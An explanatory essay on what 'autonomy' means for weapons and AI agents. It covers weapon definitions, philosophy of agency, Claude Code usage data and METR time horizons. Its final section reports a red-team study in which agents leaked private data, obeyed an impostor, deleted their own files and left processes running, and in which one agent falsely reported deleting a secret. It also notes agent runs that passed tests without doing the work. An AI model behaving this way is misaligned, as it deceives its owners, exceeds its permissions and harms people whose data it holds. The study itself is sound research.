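The British government used to say that it had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing them. Its definition was narrow enough that it could have bought weapons that searched for targets by themselves without contradicting this statement. In April 2018 the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence criticised the definition for differing from those of most other governments. The committee thought this limited Britain's part in the international debate, and recommended changing the definition to match the others. In June the government replied that it had no plans to do so.

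Britain later moved away from defining the term. In a 2022 policy on military AI, it opposed weapons that operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement", which describes the role of people without mentioning the machine's mind. In 2023 a second Lords committee was surprised to learn that the government had no working definition of an autonomous weapon. The committee recommended adopting one, but the government, which had argued that a narrow definition could soon be out of date, declined. Britain is a party to the convention and did not block the UN wording in 2026. But that October it did not join the 50 states, led by Ireland, that called for treaty negotiations, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026).

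The word "understanding" also makes the British definition hard for arms inspectors to apply. In 2017 it was safe to assume that no weapon understood its commander's intent, so none met the British definition. Language models can now turn a general instruction into a detailed plan. Suppose a drone used one to interpret the order "keep this road open until morning". Dennett would presumably say the drone understood the order if treating it as though it did led to reliable and detailed predictions. Searle would object that it was only arranging symbols. Two inspectors could therefore agree about everything the drone did and still disagree about whether the definition covered it.

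### Mines, and the word "identify"

Functional definitions have the opposite problem, because they cover devices that few people think of when they worry about killer robots. *Governing Lethal Autonomous Weapons in a New Era of Military AI* (Al Qubaisi, 2025) counts landmines among the common types of autonomous weapon. A pressure-triggered mine is about as simple as a thermostat, since it explodes when the weight on it passes a threshold. But once someone has buried it, no person chooses whom it kills. The American directive avoids the problem by explicitly excluding mines.

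In September 2025 the UN experts debated a chair's draft covering weapons that can "select and engage" a target. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* describes the choice of functions as one of the most debated issues of the week. By December the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) read "identify, select, and engage". Adding "identify" can only narrow the category. A mine that reacts to anything heavy enough arguably does not identify its target, whereas a gun that sorts radar tracks by speed and course does, at least in a limited sense.

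At the 2026 session, Nigeria's delegate praised the wording as functional and technologically neutral, according to another United Nations transcript. But "identify" can mean that a computer has matched measurements to a stored profile, which engineers can test, or, in a mental sense, that it has recognised what something is, which reopens the dispute about understanding. Drafters who remove "belief" and "intent" from a definition therefore also have to specify which observable operations the remaining verbs stand for.

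The UN text also leaves it unclear where a weapon ends. Earlier drafts required its components to be "functionally integrated", but the final text requires only that they operate together. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Aurel Sari gives the example of a weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so the earlier wording would have excluded the station. He also describes a network in which one sensor spots a target, a computer elsewhere confirms it and a third unit fires, with these roles changing from one attack to the next. Because the definition depends on what the combination can do, any sensor that might contribute could count as part of the weapon. The chair thought the old and new wording meant the same thing.

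Deciding whether a sensor is part of a weapon is like deciding whether a boiler is part of the same system as its thermostat, but here the answer has legal consequences. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to review the legality of new weapons. If the sensor counts as part of the weapon, a state that buys the sensor may have to review it too.

### What the definitions are for

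The best definition depends on which rules apply to the weapons it covers. In the United States, three senior officials normally have to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and again before the armed forces receive it. The directive exempts supervised weapons that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden attacks, provided they target equipment, not people. A close-in gun used against missiles therefore counts as autonomous but does not need the special review. The broad definition does little harm because familiar systems are exempt.

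The Red Cross's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supported the UN definition as a foundation but asked for stricter rules to go with it. It would ban weapons that a person's presence, proximity or contact can trigger. It would also restrict autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. A civilian bus may be a lawful target while it carries troops, but it could be carrying ordinary passengers again by the time a weapon strikes. Under these proposals, a weapon could meet the definition and still be lawful. Without such rules, a broad definition groups very different systems together. PAX's *Increasing Complexity* (2023) notes that some older systems stay close to their users and look only for simple targets, such as projectiles in the sky. The users can understand what might trigger the weapon and can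 switch it off when circumstances change. A mobile weapon with more complex target recognition is harder to control in this way, even if it meets the same definition.

The British definition could help people think about machines that might exist in thirty years, but it was a poor basis for a promise about the weapons a government was buying in 2017.

Countries have not yet agreed what the UN definition is for. In November 2026 the convention's members met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate a treaty. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported binding rules or were open to them, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). But decisions require consensus, and the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules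 on AI weapons* (2026) reports that Russia would not accept the word "negotiate". The conference instead gave the experts until the end of 2028 to "elaborate" an instrument, and postponed deciding whether it will be binding.

States may have been able to agree on the wording in September because little yet depended on it. Turkey, for instance, accepted the text on the understanding that the definition was only descriptive and the text created no new obligations. States may argue harder over "identify" and "capable of" if those words later determine which weapons they must give up.

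### Who is responsible when a machine chooses the target

After the 1996 accident, an inquiry found that the ship's gunnery officer had given the order to fire too early, while the plane was still in the gun's range. Placing the blame therefore required no theory of machine agency. It would have been harder if the gun had selected the plane without such an order.

The philosophers Deborah Johnson and Merel Noorman proposed in 2014 that a machine can be called an agent in three ways. Tollon, in *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines*, explains them as follows:

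- *Causal agency*: the machine makes a difference to what happens, in combination with human actions. The system that keeps a spacecraft pointing the right way is an example. Johnson distinguishes such devices from a hammer because their makers' intentions are built into how they work.
- *Surrogate agency*: the machine performs a task on somebody's behalf, without instructions for every step. An online trading system now does much of what a stockbroker used to do.
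- *Autonomous agency*: in the moral sense, the agent freely chooses how to act and can be held responsible for it. Johnson and Noorman accept that engineers call machines autonomous in a weaker sense, but reserve this one for human beings.

The close-in gun is a causal agent, and it is also a surrogate because it fires on behalf of the crew. Causal agency is too broad to help much with questions of responsibility, since even a seat belt has it. Surrogacy is more informative, but the gun has no duties of its own, unlike a human representative such as a lawyer, who must refuse to represent two clients whose interests conflict. Johnson and Noorman accept this difference, pointing out that a traffic light and a traffic officer do the same job but are not morally the same.

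A stronger objection concerns Johnson's claim that the intentions of designers and users wholly determine what such a machine does. DeepMind intended AlphaZero to win, but not to play the particular moves it discovered. If a weapon learned to recognise military trucks and then attacked an ambulance, it is possible that nobody intended the attack. Its designers or commanders could still be negligent for using something they could not predict, but their intentions alone would not show whether they were. The UN text includes a rule of this kind, which prohibits the use of a lethal autonomous weapon whose effects cannot be anticipated and limited as the laws of war require.

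### Tollon's case against the word "autonomous"

Tollon accepts causal and surrogate agency but thinks that "autonomous" does more harm than good in either of its senses. He borrows an argument against the engineering sense from the computer scientist Richard Alterman. In practice, when a system runs into an error, its developers repair it and set it running again. Its intelligence comes from both the stage when humans prepare it and the stage when it runs, though people tend to think it is autonomous in the second. Tollon concludes that nobody should call a system autonomous when discussing its design.

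This argument shows that the machine's abilities come from people, but not that it depends on people while it works. A surgeon learns her skill from teachers and may return to them for training, but she can operate without them. The gun is likewise independent of the crew during the seconds in which it tracks and fires at a missile, however many engineers have repaired it. Tollon's objection works only against someone who calls the gun autonomous without saying in what activity and independently of whom.

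Tollon's argument against the moral sense is better. Johnson grounds human autonomy in a freedom that she believes physical causes do not determine. Many philosophers reject this idea of free will, so anyone who relies on it to deny that machines are autonomous must first defend it in a much older debate. Tollon prefers to separate autonomy from responsibility. He imagines a drone that takes off, flies to a location a person has programmed into it and strikes. The people there turn out to be civilians. He says the drone was autonomous after take-off, but the fault lies with the humans who chose the location.

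That conclusion is right, but the example is too easy. The American directive would probably classify this drone as semi-autonomous at most, because a person chose the target. A drone that chooses the target itself is a harder case. If we separate autonomy from responsibility, we don't have to blame that drone just because it is autonomous, but we still have to work out whom to blame.

### Autonomy as something people confer

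Another approach starts from how people respond to a machine. In "Freedom and Resentment" (1962), the philosopher P. F. Strawson argued that holding people responsible is closely connected with feelings such as resentment and gratitude. A woman resents a man who treads on her hand if she thinks he did it out of spite, but her resentment usually fades if she learns that somebody pushed him. Some philosophers have extended this idea to machines. On one such view, a machine is autonomous when members of the moral community respond to what it does with such attitudes, including blame.

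On this view, autonomy is a status that a community confers, as it does when it accepts someone as a referee. The view requires no theory of what goes on inside the machine, and it avoids the dispute about free will. A weapon could become autonomous with no change to its machinery if soldiers and the public began to blame it instead of its users.

People can be wrong to grant or deny this status. Swearing at a printer does not make it self-governing, and slave owners' refusal to treat enslaved people as moral equals did not take away those people's capacity to live by their own principles. If only considered attitudes count, as a defender might reply, and not flashes of temper or prejudice, then something about the printer must make resentment a mistake and something about the person must make it appropriate. That difference seems a better candidate for autonomy than the resentment. The view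 also gives armed forces a convenient excuse, since public anger at a gun does little harm to the navy that deployed it.

Battaglia (2026), in *Personal Autonomy and Autonomous Systems*, suggests that the missing feature might be the ability to respond to blame. People who face blame can defend themselves, show remorse or accept that they broke a rule they share with their accusers, and Battaglia argues that machines cannot, however advanced they are. A language model can already write a convincing apology, so the argument has to rest on more than words. Battaglia draws on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that giving a reason means taking on a commitment that others can hold you to. Observers can check part of this. If a machine said that it had attacked because it mistook an ambulance for a truck, they could check whether that explained the attack and whether the machine took more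 care with ambulances afterwards. Passing this test would not establish remorse, but it would be better evidence of answerability than an apology or a crowd's anger.

No close-in gun could pass that test, so people must bear the blame for what the gun does. Battaglia cites Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, who argue that a person's presence is not enough for meaningful control. The person also needs the knowledge, capacity and opportunity to influence what happens. A sailor who has two seconds to press the stop button and no way of telling a missile from a friendly plane hardly meets that standard, but the officer who chose to leave the gun in automatic mode with friendly aircraft nearby might.

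## Claude Code: measuring how far an agent works without its user

Claude Code is a program that writes and repairs software. Its users can approve each action beforehand, watch the program and interrupt it, or leave it alone until it finishes. They have more choice than a sailor beside a close-in gun, who has only a few seconds to stop it. Anthropic, the American AI company that makes Claude Code, can see which option users choose, and so can measure operator independence in everyday work.

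Claude Code is a language-model agent, a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action and carries it out with software tools. AI researchers have no standard definition of "agent", as Lassiter and Bent complain in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), but most coding agents work in much the same way. Suppose a developer at an online shop types, "Some customers are paying twice. Find out why and fix it."

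1. The program sends the request to the language model with a list of tools, such as reading a file, changing it or running a command.
2. The model replies with a request to use one of them, for instance to search the shop's code for the part that charges cards.
3. If the action needs permission, the program shows it to the developer, who approves or refuses it.
4. The program performs the action and adds the result to the text that the model receives next.

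These steps repeat until the model finishes or asks a question, or the developer interrupts it. If a test of the repair fails, the model receives the error message and can try something else, so the agent has feedback, as a thermostat does. The developer decides what the work is for, while the model's outputs determine most of the steps. Whether such an agent could have goals of its own is a separate question.

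### How long the agent runs

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) draws on Claude Code sessions, which Anthropic can follow from start to finish, and on a sample of 998,481 individual actions by agents that customers run on Anthropic's models.

The researchers measured how long Claude Code works before it stops, a period they call a turn. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and this hardly changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, a length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. By the time of publication it had fallen to about 42 minutes. Anthropic suggests that a rapid influx of new users and a return from holiday projects to more narrowly defined work may have contributed to the fall.

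The rise was gradual, with no jump when a new model came out. The researchers infer that better models were not the whole cause, and that experienced users were probably also coming to trust the program and giving it more ambitious tasks.

Turn length is a rough measure of independence. Anthropic offers a mode of its Opus 4.6 model that produces output 2.5 times as fast. If producing output filled a 45-minute turn, the faster mode would finish the same work in 18 minutes, and the agent would look less autonomous even though nobody had supervised it more closely. A long turn may contain a difficult repair or a wait for a slow test, and the user may watch all of it or be away. An agent that never asked questions would also tend to have longer turns than one that asked when it should.

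The figures cover only interactive sessions. They probably leave out many arrangements like the one Osmani describes in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, where one program keeps several agents working continuously through a queue of jobs and a person steps in only when something fails.

The study also found that people supervise the agent differently as they gain experience. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch to automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Users also interrupted the agent more often as they gained experience, from 5% of turns among those with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users.

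People who trust the agent more also interrupt it more. Users who approve each action can stop a bad one by refusing it, so they have less need to interrupt than users who have approved everything in advance. Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving actions to monitoring them. That is plausible, but experienced users may also take on harder jobs that need more correction. And people who found the program unreliable may have stopped using it long before their 750th session, leaving a more trusting group.

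The agent also limits its own independence by stopping to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Users most often interrupted it to supply missing technical information or a correction (32% of interruptions).

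### Measuring tasks in human working time

The best-known measure of what agents can do unaided comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need, and defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the model should succeed half the time. The tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays professionals to attempt most of them, then runs the agent on the tasks several times without human help.

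METR states that the horizon is not the length of time an agent can act autonomously. An agent usually completes a task several times faster than a person does, so it may need only twenty minutes for a task that takes a person two hours.

To find the horizon, METR fits a curve relating the chance of success, p, to the human working time, t. It has this form, where h is the 50% horizon and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer:

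p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR reported in May 2026 that the best public models had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 1.5 hours. If a curve of the form p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b) fits both figures, where p is the chance of success, t is the task length and h is the 50% horizon, then b is 2/3. The same curve predicts success on about 84% of one-hour tasks and 39% of 24-hour tasks. So a model with a "12-hour horizon" would still fail at about one in six tasks that take a person an hour.

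| | Turn length | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | How long the agent runs before it stops | How long a person would need for the task |
| Setting | Real work, with a user who can interrupt | Test tasks, with no human help |
| Figures | Median about 45 seconds; 99.9th percentile about 42 minutes (February 2026) | About 12 hours at 50% success; about 1.5 hours at 80% (May 2026) |
| Effect of a model that works twice as fast | Turns become shorter | None |

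The 12-hour figure is very uncertain, with a range from 5 to 61 hours. METR (2026) measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks in its suite that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. Reviewers also rejected at least 16% of the runs that had counted as successes on tasks longer than eight hours. An agent can pass an automatic test without doing the job properly, and a user who isn't watching could also accept the work as a success.

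The growth rate of time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that counting failed human attempts lengthened the horizons by 28 to 47%, but no variation of the analysis changed their doubling time by as much as 10%. However, increasing a horizon by the same multiple is not always equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 models and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

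These figures also date quickly. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) notes that Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours two and a half months after the release of Opus 4.5, which had reached about five. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. In November, it published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new tests include much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models kept improving exponentially on tasks where a computer can check the answer, but did less well where success depends on judgment. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, although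 the newest models had risen within a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar".

Real work is often harder to specify and check than a test. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares horizons for work inside OpenAI and Google with METR-style estimates for the same models, derived from general capability scores. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times the horizon for work at OpenAI and 41 times the horizon for work at Google. A long horizon on METR's tasks is therefore good evidence that an agent can finish a clearly defined job alone, but weaker evidence about the jobs employers have.

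### From undersea robots to self-driving cars

Engineers ranked machines by how much they leave to people long before language models existed. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed a ten-level scale in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on remotely controlled underwater vehicles. An operator at the surface may be unable to guide a vehicle's every movement, because sound signals travel slowly through water and carry little information.

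At level 1 the person does everything before handing the job to the computer to carry out. At level 5 the computer selects an action and performs it if the person approves. At level 6 it goes ahead unless the person stops it in time. At level 7 it does the whole job and then reports what it did. At level 10 it also decides whether to do the job and whether to tell anyone.

Claude Code's default setting is close to level 5. With automatic approval it falls between levels 6 and 7, since it doesn't wait for objections but the user can still interrupt it. The scale combines who decides with what the person is told, so it cannot easily describe an agent that decides everything but reports constantly.

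The best-known scale today is SAE International's J3016, a standard for driving automation with six levels, from 0 to 5. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must supervise it constantly. At level 3, the system drives, but a person must be ready to take over when alerted. At level 4, the system doesn't need a person to take over within set conditions, such as one part of a city. At level 5, it can drive wherever a person could.

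The standard advises against calling any of these cars "autonomous". It notes that roboticists first used the word for systems with the ability and authority to make decisions independently, and that people later used it to mean "automated". That broader use hides whether a car depends on outside help, such as data from other vehicles. Some people also use the word only for level 5, and others for every level. In law, autonomy means self-government, but even the most advanced driving system follows its algorithms and its users' commands.

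The same objections apply to Claude Code. Its language model runs on remote servers, so Claude Code stops working if the connection fails. It also acts on requests that a user typed. It has some operator independence, but no self-sufficiency and, on this evidence, no self-government.

### One request, five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, base their scale on the part the user plays. They define an agent's autonomy as how far its makers have designed it to operate without user involvement. They illustrate their five levels with a single request for economic research, which they give to the same agent with the same tools each time. The shop's double payments show how the levels differ in programming:

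1. *Operator*: The developer reads the payment records, suspects that customers are clicking "Pay" twice and finds the relevant code. The agent explains the code when she asks and suggests lines as she types.
2. *Collaborator*: The agent drafts a plan, which she edits. She examines the payment company's records while the agent writes a test that reproduces the fault, and she can take over its part at any time.
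3. *Consultant*: The agent investigates and writes the repair, but asks her whether a second identical order within a minute is a mistake or a real purchase. She answers and comments without editing the code herself.
4. *Approver*: The agent settles that question itself. It comes back to her only for a password it lacks and for permission to put the repair on the live site.
5. *Observer*: The agent finds the fault, repairs it and updates the live site. The developer can read a log of what it did and can switch it off, but she cannot redirect it.

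The most important change here is from consultant to approver. The rule about repeated orders affects customers who actually want two of something. A consultant makes that decision, while an approver may never learn that there was a decision to make. Feng and colleagues worry that approvers will stop paying attention and agree to everything. They also point out that an agent that could earn money by itself after someone clicked "approve" would be about as risky as one that needed no click.

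An experienced Claude Code user doesn't fit neatly into any of these roles. Someone who turns on automatic approval and watches the screen doesn't approve individual actions, but can still interrupt and give new instructions, which an observer cannot.

A single level also doesn't show how people and agents divide decisions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. The same person can therefore be close to an operator during planning and close to an observer while the plan is carried out.

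### Capability, permission and use

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice separate from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while an agent that can only use a calculator has a lot of autonomy if it runs all day in the background with nobody checking it.

Their proposed test of autonomy does not fully separate autonomy from capability. An evaluator runs the agent alone, then adds increasing human help until the agent reaches a chosen success rate. The least help it needs to reach that rate determines its level of autonomy. But an agent might succeed alone by going ahead when nobody answered its questions, and the test would then put it at the highest level even if it always consulted a user who was present. The test mainly measures how much help the agent needs, which is a matter of capability.

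*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses two scales, one for what an agent can do and one for what the organisation allows it to do. Zheng, Dong and colleagues, who work at the oil company ExxonMobil, compare agents to employees who can do a job but still need approval for it. A reviewer first assesses capability, which sets an upper limit on permission, and then lowers the permitted level until the risk is acceptable. If the risk is too high even at the lowest level, the developers have to redesign the application. The risk depends largely on whether someone can undo a mistake. For example, a company can reverse a change to stored code, but not a command that has set off a chemical reaction in a plant.

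Zheng and colleagues say that a less capable system may have more freedom within a narrow scope, but their upper limits allow a simple pattern-recognition model to work only when a person calls on it. A thermostat is far simpler, yet it runs a boiler unsupervised for years. This is safe because its task is narrow and its mistakes are usually easy to notice and correct. The upper limits should therefore depend on whether a system is good enough for the particular task, as well as on its general ability.

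People may use an agent with less autonomy than it is capable of or allowed. The model in the shop may be able to repair the fault alone, and the company may allow it to change code but not the live site, but the developer may still choose to approve every edit. Even among people with 750 Claude Code sessions, more than half of sessions did not use full automatic approval.

Anthropic concludes from its study that models could handle more autonomy than people give them, which it calls a "deployment overhang". Part of its evidence is that the longest turns grew without jumping when new models were released. It also found that, among its own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025 while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Both findings are consistent with an overhang, but better models could explain much of the second. The gap between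 a five-hour horizon and a 42-minute turn is not evidence of an overhang, as Anthropic acknowledges, because the horizon measures human working time and the turn measures the agent's running time, and an agent with no unused autonomy could finish a five-hour job in 40 minutes.

In the wider sample of actions, capability and supervision were loosely connected. Humans appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Anthropic's researchers had Claude rate each action for autonomy and risk from 1 to 10. Routine checks that a computer system was working averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory averaged 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk. These ratings are rough, and some of the actions may have been simulated.

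They are also relevant to the argument in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) that risk increases as people give up control. Across different tasks, a more autonomous agent is not always riskier, because risk also depends heavily on what the agent can damage. But testing the argument requires comparing levels of autonomy within the same task, and leaving an agent alone with the chemicals would presumably be more dangerous than supervising it.

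### Is agency a property of the agent?

All these scales attribute a level of autonomy or capability to a system. In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle say they think AI researchers are wrong to treat agency this way. Drawing on sociology and anthropology, they argue that agency arises in social interaction, when people treat something as an agent and hold it accountable, so they consider it nonsensical to say that AI models have "increasing agency". They also suspect that such talk is convenient for companies, which could blame an "agent" for harm that their own product caused.

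Timaite and Castelle divide agency into flexibility and accountability. Flexibility is the capacity to control and plan behaviour and to anticipate how others will react. Accountability means that others can praise or blame the agent's behaviour and ask for its reasons, and that the agent has rights and duties. Timaite and Castelle examined six definitions of agents from the 1990s, including Franklin and Graesser's. Only one, by the multi-agent systems researcher Cristiano Castelfranchi, included any form of accountability.

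The Claude Code data support part of their case. In the study of 400,000 sessions, each prompt from a novice at the task led to about five actions, and each prompt from an expert led to about 12. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for the kind of work, its value, the user's occupation and the model family. Each step up a five-point scale of expertise was associated with about 9% more actions per prompt. The same model thus does more on its own for some people than for others. Anthropic describes autonomy in practice as "co-constructed by the model, the user, and the product". *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) similarly describes agency in chatbot conversations as emerging between the user and the chatbot.

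The length of a turn depends on the user and the settings, but the ability to complete a long task unaided is largely a property of the model and its tools. When METR gives different models the same tasks and no user, some still get much further than others. It makes sense to say that this ability is increasing.

Timaite and Castelle could answer, correctly, that both sets of figures concern flexibility and leave out accountability. Suppose two shops use the same agent in the same way, and in each it wrongly cancels a hundred orders. One shop's contract makes the agent's supplier pay for such mistakes, and the other's does not. The agent behaved identically in both shops, so its behaviour cannot explain why different people are accountable for the result.

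This shows that accountability depends on social arrangements, but not that agency does. A toddler who pulls a cup off a table has acted, although nobody holds her accountable. Timaite and Castelle may define agency to include accountability, but anyone deciding whether to leave a coding agent running overnight still needs to know what it can do.

Their warning about blame holds even if one rejects that definition. Anthropic chose to have Claude Code ask new users to approve each action. If Anthropic made automatic approval the default, turns would probably become longer and supervision looser, even with the same model and users. Anthropic would then share responsibility for the resulting mistakes.

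## Language-model agents left running: do they govern themselves?

A Claude Code session usually has one user and one job, and ends when the job is done. Other language-model agents run day and night, keep notes from one conversation to the next and take messages from anyone. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) left six such agents running for two weeks and invited twenty AI researchers to try to break them. The people who wrote to the agents wanted different things, so the experiment gives some evidence about what determines an agent's behavior when nobody is directing each step.

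### Six agents and twenty researchers

The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to messaging services, files and scheduled tasks. Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn used Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Doug and Mira used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine, an email account, access to a chat server and a command line for installing and running software. Each agent's owner set it up and could change its permissions. The agent could edit all the text files that held its personality, instructions and memories.

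Two mechanisms let an agent act without receiving a message. A "heartbeat" prompted it every 30 minutes to go through a checklist, and it could schedule tasks for particular times. An agent could have listed the steps towards a goal on its checklist and worked through them over several days. The agents rarely did this. They usually asked for detailed instructions, even when, like Ash, they had been told to act autonomously. The scheduling software often failed, which may partly explain this, but the researchers saw no change after they repaired it.

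Shapira and colleagues describe eleven cases in detail, most of them failures. Among the results were these:

- Ash disabled its own mail program to protect another person's secret. It reported that it had deleted the secret, which was still in the mailbox.
- Ash gave someone other than its owner a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with that person.
- Jarvis disclosed its owner's Social Security number, bank account number and medical details, all of which the researchers had invented.
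- Ash and Flux kept up a conversation for at least nine days, using about 60,000 tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes.
- Ash accepted an impostor as its owner and deleted its own memory and instruction files.

The agents withstood other attempts. One refused to send an email under a forged address, and another rejected more than 14 versions of a request to ignore its safety rules. The researchers were looking for failures and needed only one example to show that a failure was possible, so the cases do not show how often such things happen. Shapira and colleagues use words such as "refused" and "believed" only as shorthand for observable behaviour.

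The agents were rated at level 2 on a scale by the computer scientist Reuth Mirsky that runs from 0 (no autonomy) to 5 (full autonomy). At level 2, an agent carries out well-defined parts of a task by itself. At level 3, it also recognises when a situation is beyond its competence and hands over to a person. The agents had the powers of level 4, since they could install software and rewrite their own instructions, but they did not reliably recognise when a situation was beyond their competence.

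For hours at a time, the models' outputs determined what happened to the files, messages and software, with no owner directing each step. The agents therefore had operator independence, but they were much less independent of everyone else. According to Shapira and colleagues, they tended to satisfy whoever was speaking most urgently, recently or coercively.

### Four accounts of self-government

A person needs abilities such as reasoning and self-control to govern herself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she must also act on desires or values that are in some sense her own. Four influential accounts differ on what makes them her own. Suppose Nadia bets on horses every Saturday, using an app on her phone.

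For Harry Frankfurt, it matters whether Nadia wants her desire to bet to move her. That desire is first-order, while a desire about which of her desires should move her to act is second-order. If she wishes the urge did not move her but bets anyway, it has moved her against her will. If she wholeheartedly endorses it, she acts freely even if she could not have resisted. Frankfurt was writing about freedom of the will, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* point out, but his account became a model for theories of autonomy, and Gerald Dworkin developed a similar account.

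Critics object that a second-order desire is just one more desire. If it needs the approval of a third-order desire to count as what Nadia herself wants, the third needs the approval of a fourth, and so on. Frankfurt first replied that a decisive commitment stops this regress. Later, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, he appealed to a person's satisfaction with her motives, meaning that she feels no restlessness or resistance about them. Dworkin stopped requiring people to identify with their desires and instead required that they be able to ask whether they do.

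These replies do not rule out manipulation, because a skilled hypnotist could give Nadia the urge, her approval of it and her contentment with both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) explains that strict defenders of this approach accept this consequence, since for them it makes no difference where an attitude came from.

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza focus on the process that leads to an action. It must allow a person to recognise a reasonable range of reasons and to act differently in response to some of them. Their subject was moral responsibility, but writers on autonomy have borrowed the idea. If Nadia would stop betting on learning that the races were fixed, or that she could not pay her rent, her betting responds to reasons. One objection is that a person who misses such reasons may still be governing herself, but badly. One possible reply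 is that most people want to do what they have good reason to do, so someone who misses those reasons has not really authorised what she does.

A scientist could secretly implant in someone a process that responds well to reasons. Fischer and Ravizza reply that the process must also be the person's own. It becomes hers as she grows up, when she comes to see herself as the source of what it does and accepts that others may fairly praise or blame her for it. Critics answer that the scientist could implant this attitude too, so Fischer and Ravizza require that the attitude rest on the person's own evidence about herself.

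Michael Bratman's account is about plans. Suppose Nadia decides to save for a nursing course. The decision settles what she will do with her wages, so she no longer considers each bet on its merits. Because of it, she rules out conflicting spending and looks for means, such as a savings account. She does not reopen the question every Saturday, but may reconsider if the course closes. Bratman later emphasised policies about what to count as a reason, such as giving no weight to the thrill of winning. He argues that these policies represent where Nadia stands because they connect what she does now with what she does next year.

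This avoids the regress, since a policy gets its authority from organising Nadia's life and needs no approval from a higher level. Manipulation remains a problem, because somebody could implant a policy. A defender of Bratman might reply that an implanted policy becomes Nadia's own if she keeps reviewing it, could drop it and still lives by it.

John Christman makes a person's history part of the definition of autonomy. Suppose the company behind the app arranged for Nadia to win often in her first month, and her love of betting grew from that. On Christman's account, the desire is her own only if she did not resist the way it developed, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention to it. If the truth about those early wins would appal her, she is not autonomous in her betting, though she may be in the rest of her life.

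The regress can return here, because indoctrination may have shaped the judgment a person uses to review her past. Christman replies that the review must itself be reasonably rational and free of influences that prevent reflection. Philosophers dispute whether this is enough, because it requires identifying those influences without already assuming what autonomy is.

### Testing the agents without mental words

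All four accounts use mental vocabulary, but each also describes a pattern that an observer could look for in a machine.

| Account | Functional version | A possible experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt and Dworkin | A process checks proposed actions and can block them | Propose an action that conflicts with the system's standing rules |
| Fischer and Ravizza | Choices change with relevant reasons | Change one relevant fact, then one irrelevant detail |
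| Bratman | Commitments persist and constrain later choices | Interrupt a project and offer an incompatible one |
| Christman | No value came in by a route that bypasses revision | Reveal where a value came from and see whether the system can revise it |

The agents did block some actions. Jarvis refused to alter stored emails directly, although it had the technical means and a researcher kept pressing it to. Ash stopped to ask for confirmation before resetting its mail program, which it called a "nuclear" option. But this check applied the wrong standard, because Ash asked the person who wanted the secret kept rather than the owner whose mail was at stake.

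On another occasion Ash started two background programs that would run forever. When someone asked what would happen with ten of them, it correctly listed the problems, including wasted resources, but left its own two running. A check that identifies a problem but doesn't affect what happens next does not meet the functional version of Frankfurt's account.

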